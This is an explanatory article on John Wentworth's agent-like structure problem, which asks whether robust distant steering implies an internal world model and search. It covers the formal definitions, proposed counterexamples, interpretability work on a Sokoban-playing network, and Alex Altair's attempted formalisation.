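# John Wentworth's agent-like structure problem: what would have to be proved, and how far attempts have got

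## What Wentworth asked to have proved

The agent-like structure problem is the question of whether a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a narrow set of outcomes must contain a model of the world and a process that searches for plans. It is an open question in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical accounts of what an agent is. John Wentworth, a researcher in that field, gave the question its best-known form in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022).

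The problem depends on the distinction between what a system does and how it is organised inside. Two devices that give driving directions in a town can behave alike but have different structures. One is a lookup table that stores a route, worked out in advance, for every pair of start and destination. The other is a route planner, which holds a map and searches it for a route whenever a driver enters a destination. As long as the roads don't change, both give every driver the same directions. The conjecture is that designs with neither a model nor search cannot produce behaviour that is demanding enough.

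*Agent structure problem*, a page by Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, gives reasons why the answer matters to AI safety either way. Developers train machine-learning systems to a performance target, which describes behaviour. If behaviour implies structure, that target also puts a bound on how agentic the system is, without anyone having to inspect its internals. If it does not, systems could exist that perform reliably across many environments without being agents inside, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous.

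### Where the question came from

Dovetail traces the idea, within agent foundations, to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant acknowledged that he did not have a well-specified question. He wanted to know whether anyone could define the terms so that "agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture" is true, useful and faithful to the intended idea, and he mostly doubted it. It would be easy to make the claim true but empty by defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

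He did not accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample. Somebody has to fill the table in, and perhaps the only way is to run an agent-like architecture first. His longer version therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to your attention. The table of driving directions satisfies this version because the person who compiled it searched a map. Wentworth's version is stricter because it requires the model and the search to be inside the system.

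Wentworth proposed a research programme for such questions in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent some pressure (natural selection, machine-learning training, the need to turn a profit) favours across a broad class of environments. It need not mention selection. It can show that any strategy lacking some property does worse than another strategy, and leave the reader to infer which one survives. Wentworth wanted such theorems to settle what components an agent has, what passes between them, and how these abstract components relate to what the agent is physically made of. His list of open questions includes whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal architecture.

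The coherence theorems, Wentworth's usual example of existing results, fall short of what he wanted proved. They show that if no other strategy dominates an agent's strategy, the agent acts as though it maximised expected utility, but they don't show that the agent contains a utility function. Nayebi (2026) has since used the term "selection theorems" in a conference paper, *What Capable Agents Must Know*, for results he proves about agents acting under uncertainty.

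Thomas Kwa put together the statement that Wentworth set out to clarify, taking the premise from Wentworth's own words. It appears in a comment on Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), where Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise theorem statement and proved it in full before Wentworth did. A disproof would also qualify if it came with a proof of some well-motivated weaker statement. Partial contributions would earn a proportional share, and the sum would shrink to zero over roughly twelve months. The offer was Kwa's, although Dovetail's page credits it to Wentworth. When another user later asked for news, Kwa pointed to Wentworth's clarification and said he had heard that the bounty would go on the prize platform Superlinear, though he did not know if or when. Other people had also asked Wentworth about prize problems, usually hoping that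 he would judge the entries. Wentworth published his post on 29 September 2022 to set out what he would accept, because he expected entrants to solve the wrong problem in several predictable ways.

### The premise and the conclusion

With Wentworth's one correction, the statement runs as follows.

- Premise: a system acts on "far-away parts of the world" and robustly steers them into a relatively small share of the states they could be in.
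- Conclusion: very likely, with a probability that approaches 1 as model size, optimisation power or something similar grows, the system has "an internal world-model and search process".

Kwa's version lacked the word "robustly", which Thane Ruthenis proposed as a correction in a comment. The word excludes things that hit their target only under one special set of conditions. Ruthenis gave the example of a thermostat that holds a room's temperature steady even while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool the room. Wentworth replied that he had meant robustness all along and had not noticed the omission.

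Wentworth offers a typical mathematical picture to explain the other phrases, but does not insist on it. In it, the world is a large graphical model, a network in which each node is a variable, such as the temperature of one patch of air at one moment, and each arrow is a direct influence. Part of the network is labeled "system" and the rest is its environment.

To steer something into a small part of its state space is, roughly, to lower its entropy. The entropy of a variable X is

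H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the smallest number of bits, on average, in which one can record its value. Suppose an unheated room is equally likely to end up at any of sixteen temperatures. Its entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If a heater always brings it to one of two temperatures, each equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit.

Low entropy by itself leaves out which states the system steers towards, so *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* uses a closely related quantity. Wentworth fixes a probability distribution M that favours the target states, designs the most economical code for M, and counts the bits which that code needs, on average, to record the world as it really is. If P is the real distribution, the average is

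H(P) + D(P‖M),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P lies from M. His example is a builder who turns piles of lumber into a house. In a code that keeps its short strings for worlds with a house in them, the finished site takes fewer bits to describe than the lumber did. Ordinary goals fit the same mould. For a utility function u, let M(x) be proportional to e^(αu(x)) for some positive α; then minimising the average code length is the same as maximising expected utility (infinite worlds need extra care).

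Wentworth gives no figure for "relatively small", and the choice matters. A commenter called localdeity imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and a goal that rules out a random quarter of them. Perfect success still leaves 99.58 of the original 100 bits. Whoever states the theorem will have to pick a threshold or make the conclusion depend on the number of bits removed.

"Far away" takes two more definitions. The mutual information between X and Y is

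I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

the number of bits that knowing Y tells you, on average, about X. Flip a fair coin and have a clerk write down the result. A perfect clerk's note carries 1 bit about the coin. If the clerk errs 11% of the time it carries about half a bit, and if he writes at random it carries none.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, leaves the inside of some region statistically independent of everything outside:

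I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

Say Ann whispers a word to Ben, and Ben whispers what he heard to Carl. Knowing Ann's word helps you guess what Carl heard. But once you know what Ben whispered, knowing Ann's word doesn't help any further, so Ben's whisper is a blanket between Ann's word and what Carl heard. Wentworth's physical example, in *The Telephone Theorem*, is a closed box. Its contents can affect the world outside only through the walls, or through the state of things at the moments when someone closes and opens it.

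Distance is then defined by a sequence of nested blankets, such as the successive layers of air around a hot toaster. Each layer has at most as much information about the toaster as the layer inside it, and mutual information cannot fall below zero, so the amount must approach a limit. Layers far from the toaster therefore pass on almost all of the information that remains. Wentworth proves that perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of one layer equals some function of the next with probability 1. In a sealed box of gas, energy, volume and the number of molecules are preserved in this way, but the record of which molecules hit each other is not. A system can steer something far away only through the few quantities that are preserved over that distance.

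The layers can also be moments in time, as when a host prepares today for a party next month. Wentworth requires the distance because without it the premise is trivial. One can always describe a rock as optimising its own motions by treating whatever it does as its goal.

The conclusion includes a probability clause mainly to allow for compression arguments, according to *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. These are arguments that, among large systems that do the job, those with a compact internal organisation vastly outnumber the rest. Wentworth does not specify what should grow, or what population of systems the probability ranges over. Both choices matter because a lookup table that works is a possible system, so the conclusion depends on how rare such systems are.

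### What counts as a search process and a world model

Wentworth defines both parts by their interfaces. A search process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It does not have to list possible actions and evaluate each one. He calls that brute-force search and says people commonly mistake it for what he means.

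A world model is a data structure that represents the world. It takes in observations, probably updates itself on them, and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth calls the form of these queries a "wide-open question". The goal probably also contains pointers into the world model. For example, a person who wants the room warmer wants a change in something that their model represents as temperature.

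In the route planner, the world model is the map. Reports of closed roads are its observations, and it answers queries such as which roads leave a given junction and how long each one takes. The search process receives "the station" and returns a list of turns. If it receives "the hospital" instead, it runs the same routine over the same map.

The claim that these are separate modules is what makes the conclusion structural, and Wentworth states it with a Markov blanket. The goal going in and the plan coming out together screen off the search process from the rest of the system and the environment. Read literally, this fails even for the route planner. The routine's discarded half-routes contain travel times that it got from the map, so they carry information about traffic which the destination and the final route do not. The repair is fairly obvious, though the post does not spell it out: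 count the queries and their answers as part of the blanket too. The modularity claim about the planner is then

I(search internals; everything else | goal, plan, queries and answers) ≈ 0.

A device whose programmer had scattered the travel times through the search code would have no such clean separation. Wentworth uses "≈" because he only asks that the information crossing the blanket be close to zero. A cosmic ray may cross the blanket causally by flipping a bit in somebody's brain, but it carries no useful signal from outside.

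The definition of search may be too broad. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on an earlier post of Wentworth's that uses the same definition, pointed out that it seems to cover matrix inversion for least-squares problems, the textbook method for fitting a line to data, which takes a problem and returns a solution. The table of driving directions raises the same difficulty, since it accepts a destination and returns a route, but it lacks a separate model that can be updated with news about the roads and queried. Excluding such cases therefore depends largely on the phrase "fairly broad range" and the requirement of a distinct world model, and a formal theorem would have to make both precise.

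### Why expect it to be true

Most of Wentworth's positive case is in the post Sourbut was commenting on, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (August 2022). It begins with the observation that you can give a person nearly any task, such as finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, and they will work out how to do it. People work through a problem in parts instead of generating complete plans and rejecting the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, notices that the calendar is the tight constraint, finds a free slot, and only then picks whichever store is near. Generating whole plans at random scales very badly as a problem gains dimensions, so most of the work of solving a big problem is breaking it into small ones.

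Much of that cutting relies on heuristics. One general way to produce a heuristic is to relax the problem by ignoring all but one constraint, then use the solution to this easier problem to guide the original search. Such heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whether you are driving to the station or the hospital. One search routine can therefore reuse these heuristics across many goals.

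Wentworth then turns to compression, arguing that evolution and training both favour compact policies. In a neural network, a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible settings and training is more likely to find it. If the town in the driving example has 1,000 junctions and 20 bridges, each either open or closed, a complete table needs a route for each of 999,000 pairs of start and destination under each of 2²⁰ patterns of bridges, or about a trillion routes. The planner needs only one map, twenty bits for the bridges and a short program.

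Ruthenis thought the argument understated the selection pressure for generality, because agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they cannot have memorised a response. When failure in those situations is fatal, they select for generality directly. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this point.

Ivan Vendrov accepted the part about heuristics, and said it moved him substantially towards expecting search inside trained networks, but he rejected the part about compression. He wrote that standard training with weight decay finds networks with small weights, which is different from finding networks with a short description. He also argued that if trained networks left most of their parameters free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, whereas in 2022 they managed about twofold before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that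 a twofold reduction already implies a great deal of freedom, and that free directions in parameter space need not line up with individual parameters that could be deleted. He also had some mathematics, not fully formalised, suggesting that networks with fewer independent features sit in broader basins of the loss, which would link small weights more closely to low complexity. The compression argument is therefore a reason to look for a theorem, but it is still some way from a proof.

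The argument is also more about search than about world models. Ruthenis sketched an argument for world models in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. He argued that to control something distant, a system must control the causal path to it and offset other influences on it. Both require prediction, and any internal process that makes this possible is a world model "by definition". This last step falls short of what Wentworth wants, because it identifies the model by its function, while he wants a subsystem that one could locate and separate from the rest of the system.

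### How Wentworth would judge an answer

Wentworth's rules for a proposed solution come down to four.

1. Behavioural equivalence earns no credit. To prove that a system acts as if it had a model and a goal leaves its insides open. On this ground Wentworth gives zero both to the coherence theorems and to the Good Regulator theorem, an older result about controllers and models.
2. The framework must be expressive enough for the everyday world. A Markov decision process in which the agent sees the full state will not do, because nothing in it is hidden. Nor will a state machine with fewer than exponentially many states. The framework may ignore things that hardly matter in daily life, such as quantum mechanics.
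3. The framework must be able to describe neural networks and living organisms, at least in principle, without an exponential blow-up. A theory built on state machines had better cope well with exponentially large state spaces.
4. A disproof faces a higher bar than a proof. A proof may use any one framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof has to rule out every such framework.

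The fourth rule is a response to an argument that Wentworth expected to see often. Someone models the system and its environment as arbitrary programs, invokes Rice's theorem (no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes), and concludes that the conjecture fails. This doesn't persuade Wentworth, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs, and because Rice's theorem applies only if the claim takes a rather particular form. His model of a good negative result is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel worked in one formal system of arithmetic, but his proof carries over in an obvious way to any other that is expressive enough.

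A disproof must also hold in environments structured like the real world, which has causal structure in space and time, a finite speed for signals, and laws that are the same everywhere and always. Ignoring such structure can make a disproof misleading. For example, one can "prove" that learning is impossible by allowing such a general class of functions that a learner would need exponentially many data points, even though people do learn.

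Wentworth gives more latitude to someone with a positive result. He calls it "totally fair game" to add conditions to the premise, as Ruthenis did with robustness, and leaves the judge to decide and explain when a condition is too restrictive to count. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), which reports on a team project that ended without a theorem, asks under which conditions the behaviour implies the structure.

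These lopsided rules make the conjecture hard to disprove. A commenter asked whether a single system that steered distant parts of the world, with neither a model nor planning, would be enough to disprove it. Wentworth answered that in principle it could be, but that if faced with such a case he would not be surprised to conclude that the problem description had left something out.

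## Counterexamples and objections to the statement

Alex Flint, a commenter, asked Wentworth about a single system that would disprove the conjecture. Wentworth asked whether he had one in mind, perhaps a thermometer, and Flint gave four. He called them naive and did not think they ruled the conjecture out. Another commenter, Shmi, gave a fifth. All five appear in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, and they are useful mainly for showing which words in the statement need to be more precise.

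### Five things that steer without planning

Shmi's proposed counterexample is a black hole, which pulls in matter from far away but has no world model or search process, mostly because "it is all vacuum". Whether the matter ends up in a "relatively small" set of states depends on which variables are counted, and the premise doesn't specify them. Seen from outside, a black hole has only a mass, a charge and a spin, so whatever fell in has ended up in a very small set of visible states. But physicists also assign it an enormous entropy, far more than the matter had before it fell in, so by that measure the matter now occupies a larger part of its state space.

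Flint's example of a nuclear bomb raises the same difficulty. A bomb very reliably changes many distant objects, but leaves them in a high-entropy state. Flint conceded that this is perhaps not a small part of the state space, and Eigil Rischel replied that a large part of the state space is basically what "high entropy" means. That reply works as long as one tracks every fragment. But if the only variables are whether each of ten buildings is standing, and each is equally likely to be standing or not beforehand, the bomb reduces the entropy from 10 bits to 0.

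Adam Jermyn's reply doesn't depend on the choice of variables. He wrote that a bomb succeeds by brute force, because almost nothing can withstand that much energy. So perhaps the theorem should require the actions to be specific to the starting situation. A bomb fails this condition because it does the same thing wherever it goes off, so its action has zero mutual information with its surroundings. The condition is an improvement, but a weak one, since a thermostat also meets it by switching the heater on only when the room is cold.

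The pathogen example tests the requirement that a system steer "robustly". A virus released into a large population steers many people into the state "coughing" without planning anything. Flint mentioned a possible answer, that somebody who does plan must have built the virus. That answer requires counting agent-like structure in a system's causal history, which Garrabrant's version allows and Wentworth's doesn't, and it fails anyway for viruses that nobody built. Jermyn answered that an unchanging virus doesn't steer robustly, because immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines. Real viruses do change, but then an evolving lineage does the steering, which makes the case like Flint's example of a colonising species.

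Flint imagined finding a zero-day exploit (a way through a security hole that nobody has fixed yet) in the Linux kernel and writing a script that makes his computer wait 24 hours, then take over many others on the internet. His computer seems to be doing the takeover, though it has neither a model nor a planning routine. But the example may not fit the statement's terms "system" and "very likely". Jermyn pointed out that the script works only until someone patches the hole, whereas an agent could find another. Rischel argued that the vast majority of states a computer could start in contain no such script, and that one becomes likely only if the system includes the programmer, who has a world model.

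Flint replied that the same reasoning rules out the programmer. Very few arrangements of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms are a person intent on taking over the internet, and a single exploit is much simpler than a human being. He is right about that comparison. Wentworth's conclusion is about how common planners are among the systems that do the job, and if the job is one break-in, short scripts are more common. Jermyn's point changes the job to breaking in repeatedly as exploits are patched. Suppose that a stored exploit takes 10,000 bits, that a program able to find exploits takes a million, and that each patch makes one exploit useless. If the system has to outlast more than a hundred patches, the program is shorter than a stored list of exploits, so Rischel's argument works only if the premise includes robustness.

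The colonising species, in which animals spread out from one place and alter the land they settle, is the hardest of the five cases. Flint suggests treating the generations that went through natural selection as the system, and the individual animals as something like messages or missiles. The system then seems to exert robust, though slow, control at a distance. Adding conditions to the premise does little to exclude this case, since the animals are fitted to their surroundings and the lineage adapts when those change. But it is hard to identify a "world model" or a "search process" in the system. Jermyn said this case confused him most. He allowed that DNA adapted to the world is a sort of model, and that mating choices are a sort of very short-sighted planning, but he suspected that a claim needing so many caveats uses the wrong concepts.

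Flint agreed, and offered a cleaner version. A central computer sends out robots that follow simple policies, such as going somewhere and collecting a resource. Each day it picks the robots that did best and deploys more like them. It is hard to identify a model in this system. To speed the process up, the computer could train a predictor on the robots' video to map policies to likely outcomes, then search for policies with good predicted outcomes. This version clearly has a world model and a search process, but they were added to improve the performance of a process that had neither in any clear form. Flint suspected that explicit modelling followed by explicit search is just one architecture, which human engineers happen to have settled on.

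By Wentworth's definitions, the slow factory already has something like a search process, because one can change the objective from ore to timber and run the same routine. It lacks a model to query, so it tries its candidates in the real world and waits a day for the results. A premise that required only robustness would not exclude the factory or natural selection, but one that limited the number of real-world trials might.

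### How robust, and against what

Ruthenis's example of a thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it shows how demanding the word "robustly" can be. An ordinary thermostat follows one rule, and the enemy could defeat it by cutting its power, removing a window, or holding a match to the sensor so that the heater stays off. A device that kept the room warm regardless would have to foresee such moves or work out responses as they came. Since it would have limited memory and processing power, Ruthenis expected it to converge on a general-purpose algorithm that extracts solutions from a world model, whatever the goal.

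Wentworth requires the system and its target to be "fully exposed" to the world, because if they were hidden behind an event horizon, simple heuristics could deal with the few outside influences that remained. A theorem therefore has to say which disturbances the system must withstand. If the list is too short, the virus and the script satisfy the premise again. If it covers every possible adversary, nothing satisfies the premise, since even a human couldn't hold the room's temperature against a civilisation, and the theorem is vacuously true. Wentworth allows such conditions and leaves whether one is too restrictive to be judged in hindsight.

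### Modelling and planning in one loop

In his strongest objection, Flint accepts the premise but disputes the modularity claim. He starts from an agent with a separate world model and planner, both of which work by some kind of gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error). From it he builds another agent, which begins with an initial plan and repeats three steps.

1. Sample N world models.
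2. Evaluate how well each one fits the data.
3. For each model, take a gradient step on the plan, weighted by that fit.

This agent never stores a best world model or a probability distribution over models. Flint appeals to convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent to argue that the agent's plan should still converge to the one it would have reached using an explicit distribution.

A toy case makes this concrete. A rower has to choose a correction x for a current that may run either way. If the current runs left, the loss is (x − 1)², so the best correction is 1. If it runs right, the loss is (x + 1)² and the best correction is −1. The data favour the first model, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is

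0.8 · 2(x − 1) + 0.2 · 2(x + 1) = 2x − 1.2,

which is zero at x = 0.6. If the rower starts at 0 and moves by a tenth of the gradient each time, the plan goes to 0.12, then 0.216, then about 0.293, and settles at 0.6. A rower with an explicit probability distribution would minimise the expected loss,

0.8(x − 1)² + 0.2(x + 1)² = x² − 1.2x + 1,

and this also has its minimum at 0.6. The finished plan doesn't reveal the beliefs behind it, since someone who was certain that the right correction was 0.6 would have chosen the same one.

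The convergence claim holds here because the loss has a single minimum. With many local minima, the two agents might stop in different ones. Flint also granted that the tangled agent generally needs more computation, and the difference can be very large. In the town with 20 bridges, there are about a million possible models of which bridges are open. If the traffic reports fit only one of them, an agent that samples 100 models a round will sample the right one about once in 10,000 rounds, whereas the ordinary route planner reads the reports and updates its map.

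If the construction works, it refutes the claim that every good agent keeps its model and planner separate. Flint later made the stronger claim that every cleanly separated program has an equally good tangled counterpart, but the two are equally good only in the limit of infinite time. The construction doesn't settle whether the most efficient agent has to separate its model and planner, and Flint thought a proof that it must would be very interesting. It also doesn't refute Wentworth's "very likely" claim, which depends on how common tangled agents are.

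In 2025 a reader called Q Home asked Flint, in effect, whether the procedure still hid a model. Q Home asked what it means to sample N world models, whether the agent must still do its modelling independently of planning to find the models that fit, and whether it stores a pointer to the best ones even if no model is in memory. These are good questions, because in the rower's case some routine has to compare each model with the data in every round and return 0.8 or 0.2. That routine takes in observations and answers queries, so one could arguably draw a Markov blanket around the sampling and scoring and call the contents a world model. Flint suspected that he could entangle the two parts further, but he didn't show how.

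Q Home also wondered why modelling and search should count as two things, when the same heuristics might serve for both. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on splitting agents into components, claims only that an agent's functions have to be present in some form, possibly as an "intertwined mess", and that some possible agents keep them cleanly apart. Flint's example doesn't contradict this weaker claim.

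### Energy as well as information

In response to Flint's bomb example, a commenter called tailcalled said that a system can only optimise if it has enough "energy" to control the level below. Flint agreed that a purely algorithmic account misses something. He said he could run a very general modelling and planning program on his computer, connected to real sensors and actuators, and it would be too slow to do much of interest. So agent-like structure isn't sufficient for steering, but Wentworth only asks whether it is necessary.

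In *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* (August 2024), tailcalled makes the fuller argument. In the usual picture, which leaves out energy, an agent exchanges information with the world through a Markov blanket, forms something like a Bayesian model of the world, and picks the best action. tailcalled argues that such an agent suffers from information overload because it tries to capture everything that helps to predict anything else. In a video of colliding cubes, for example, twelve numbers fix the state of each rigid cube: three for position, three for orientation, and six for how fast these change. Scratches and odd lighting may take many more bits to describe, but a scratch displaces very little mass compared with the mass of the cube. On this view, a useful representation should track the energy in a system more than it maximises mutual information with the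 observations.

If that is right, it affects the statement itself, because Wentworth's account of steering uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which tailcalled rejected in the replies as a measure of a good approximation. Wentworth has a partial defence, because he requires the steered part of the world to be far away, and energy is one of the few quantities about which information survives at a distance. But a camera can send a picture of a scratch around the world, which weakens this defence.

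One reader objected that people ignore most energy, such as the large amount in the oceans that nobody can use, and that what matters is free energy, the part that can do work. The reply was that free energy is easy to get for anyone with electricity and food. Another reader thought that agents could learn what matters by stacking the cubes and knocking them over, but tailcalled answered that handling the cubes makes new scratches, which the model will then try to predict. A further problem, acknowledged in the post, is that a neural network can't determine the true energy from a set of pictures, and nobody has shown that a different loss function would solve this.

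### Language models, and a small network that plans

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, tries to explain why the language models of early 2026 didn't seem to be the almost uncontrollable optimisers that its writer, in 2019, would have expected any system so capable to be. It proposes that a language model holds a vast number of short computations, or circuits, which overlap in the same neurons. Some quick parallel process selects the circuits that suit the input, and one circuit's output can serve as another's input. The circuits have to be short because the network has a fixed number of layers and each operation in a layer adds little depth. For example, summing 12,288 numbers, the width of GPT-3, takes 13 or 14 rounds of adding in pairs. As evidence, the post mentions that models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details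 of a failed attempt to form a complicated new one.

The post concedes that chains of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons, complicate its argument because they allow vastly more steps in series. Its writer thought that passing everything through one token at a time, at roughly ten bits each, would still make general-purpose search awkward. Commenters replied that later positions can also read the network's earlier internal states directly. One expected many short circuits in series, each determining which to trigger next, and thought this structure "can be very agentic, when large enough". That seems the most serious objection, since the route planner's program also consists of short steps. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the same image for a different claim, that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contain sufficiently similar ones. That claim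 is about performance, and it could be true of a network with or without search inside.

Finding out whether a network searches requires looking inside it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The training was "model-free", meaning that nobody built a world model into the agent, so the paper uses a definition of planning that doesn't require a built-in one. To count as planning, the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

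The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the network's activations as input. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The decoded plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved.

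In the main intervention test, the researchers used levels designed with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's activations to represent the short route as never used and the long one as the way to go. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Interventions on the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, against about 30% with random probes. Interventions on the path of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% with random probes. The plans therefore help cause the behaviour. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

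Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed the same kind of network in more detail. They found the plan in 59 of its channels, each of which is a grid of activations that matches the board. Wiping those channels' memory of the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The weights that extend a plan from square to square also encode where each move leads, which is part of a model of the game. When a path meets an obstacle, the same weights carry a negative signal back along the path and prune it.

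This trained network is close to what Flint described. It has a kind of search process, but part of its world model lies in the weights that do the searching, so a blanket around either one would contain part of the other. A theorem that guaranteed two separate modules, one for search and one for the world model, would be false of this network unless its premise required more than Sokoban does. Wentworth's premise might require more, since he wants a framework in which the world has hidden state, and a Sokoban board is fully visible.

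## Writing the question as a mathematical statement

Whether a network like the Sokoban player counts as an exception depends on what the theorem claims, and Wentworth stated it mostly in words. In early 2024, Alex Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and they spent a few hours a week trying to make the question precise. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, published that April, he set out what he calls a "loose formalism". It lists the mathematical objects a theorem would need but leaves most of their definitions open, and the answer could depend on which definitions are chosen.

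### Two halves that take turns

Altair splits the world into a policy and an environment. The environment has a state s, and the policy has a memory state m. At each step the environment shows the policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and returns an action, and the environment updates its own state. For simplicity, every observation and action is a single bit. Four functions describe the exchange:

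- obs(s) is the observation that the environment shows in state s.
- Φ_π(m, o) is the policy's new memory after it receives observation o.
- act(m) is the action that the policy takes with memory m.
- Φ_env(s, a) is the environment's new state after action a.

One full turn therefore takes the environment from s to

Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s)))).

The policy sees only obs(s) and not s itself, so the environment can have hidden state, as Wentworth requires.

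*When does external behaviour imply internal structure?*, a post from the same camp project, gives a good small example. The environment holds a number, which the policy can see, and two buttons. One button raises the number and the other lowers it, but which one raises it varies between environments. Suppose the policy has to bring the number to 0 from any starting value. A policy without memory always presses the same button at −1, and in some environments that button lowers the number. So any policy that succeeds in all of them must have a memory. Behaviour does imply structure here, though the policy only has to learn one bit about its environment and can then follow a fixed rule.

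### Which environments, and which policies

Altair runs every policy in a whole class of environments, which all share one set of possible states so that he can compare the results. The class has to be varied enough that no simple trick works in every environment. His example of a class that fails this test is mazes without loops, where anyone who follows the left-hand wall will reach the end without a map or a plan. In his closing talk for the camp, *What "structure" is and why it matters* (2024), he said that an algorithm that solved all mazes would be impressive but wouldn't have to be an agent.

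The policies have to be algorithms because a mathematical function has no internal structure, as Dovetail explains in *Behavior versus structure*. A function is a set of input–output pairs, so x + x and 2x are the same function, although they describe different procedures. An algorithm also has a definite length, which a function lacks because infinitely many algorithms of different lengths compute it. Altair wants the class of policies to include lookup tables, ideal agents and approximations to them, and the algorithms inside trained networks, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

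### Score, filter, limit

Each policy π gets a score, perf(π, t), for how well it has done across all the environments by time t. Altair tentatively requires only that if every state one policy reaches is worse than every state another reaches, the first policy scores lower. Expected utility is the natural candidate. It needs a utility for each state and a probability for each environment. Because probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite list, he would give more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. Scoring by utility doesn't assume the conclusion, because a policy can push the world towards better states without calculating any utilities. He suspects that a ranking of the states might be enough, but doesn't know when a ranking is sufficient to compare whole collections of histories.

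High scores alone can't establish structure, because for any policy there is a lookup table that behaves identically. A commenter on *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* illustrated the general point with a box with a red button on top and a wire coming out. Pressing the button puts a current through the wire. The box may contain a plain switch, or the button may send a radio signal to a computer that closes the circuit. One can't tell which from behaviour without assuming something about the inside.

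Altair's assumption is a limit on length. He keeps the policies that score at least r and whose descriptions take at most n bits:

POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

Either number can be set badly. If n is too small, no policy that fits within it will perform well, so n must be at least the length of an ideal agent. In his talk, Altair describes such an agent as starting with prior beliefs over all possible worlds, updating them on its observations by Bayes' rule, working out what every action would lead to in every world, and taking the action with the highest expected utility. This procedure is short to describe but hopelessly slow to run. The formalism limits a program's length but not its running time, so it easily admits exhaustive search but might exclude a much faster planner with a large stock of heuristics. That is a problem because Wentworth expects real search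 to depend on heuristics.

Raising the threshold r indefinitely would eventually exclude every policy, because after t steps a policy can have produced only 2^t different sequences of actions, which allow only finitely many scores. Altair replaces r with δ, the gap between a policy's score and the ideal score.

He then introduces a degree of agent structure, struct(π), between 0 and 1. An ideal agent has degree 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. The theorem he would like supplies a function ε such that

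struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n) for every π in POL(t, δ, n).

One could then calculate the least agent structure a machine-learning model must have from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. The statement is trivially true if ε is 1. For it to be useful, ε should fall to 0 as t grows and δ shrinks. (Altair's printed formula sends both t and δ to infinity, but δ is the gap from ideal performance, so it has to go to 0.) Altair also expects ε to fall as n comes down towards the length of the ideal agent.

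He doesn't promise that the limit exists. It might hold only as time grows, or only as performance improves, or some policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure at all. He also lists other forms that a theorem could take:

- Any policy that does better than average has some agent structure.
- The only optimal policy is the agent itself.
- Policies that do well end up containing a model of their particular environment.
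- Agent structure is formally undecidable.

### How long a table has to be

A table needs a row for every sequence of observations that the policy might have received. With binary observations over 20 steps there are 2 sequences of length one, 4 of length two, and so on up to 2²⁰, which makes

2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 rows.

A complete table covering 40 steps has about 2.2 trillion rows. Even if each row took only one bit, a limit of a million bits would exclude complete tables covering 19 or more steps. A fixed n is therefore enough to exclude complete tables once the number of steps is large enough.

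This count assumes that every sequence can occur, which depends on the environments. If there are only 100 environments, all deterministic and each with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy will produce at most 100 histories. A table for 20 steps then needs no more than 2,000 rows. The length limit therefore works only if the class of environments is rich, and Altair suggests letting the size of the class grow in the limit too.

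Could clever encoding rescue the table? Alfred Harwood, a member of the camp team, worked out in 2025 how far it can help. Suppose that a table has m entries, counting both inputs and outputs, and that entry i appears nᵢ times. If its codeword has lᵢ bits, the entries take up Σ nᵢlᵢ bits in total. For a program to read the codewords without separators between them, their lengths must satisfy Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. The shortest lengths that do so are lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), and the table then takes

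L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) = mH bits,

where H is the entropy of an entry picked at random. This total keeps growing as one tests more inputs, while a program that computes the function stays the same length.

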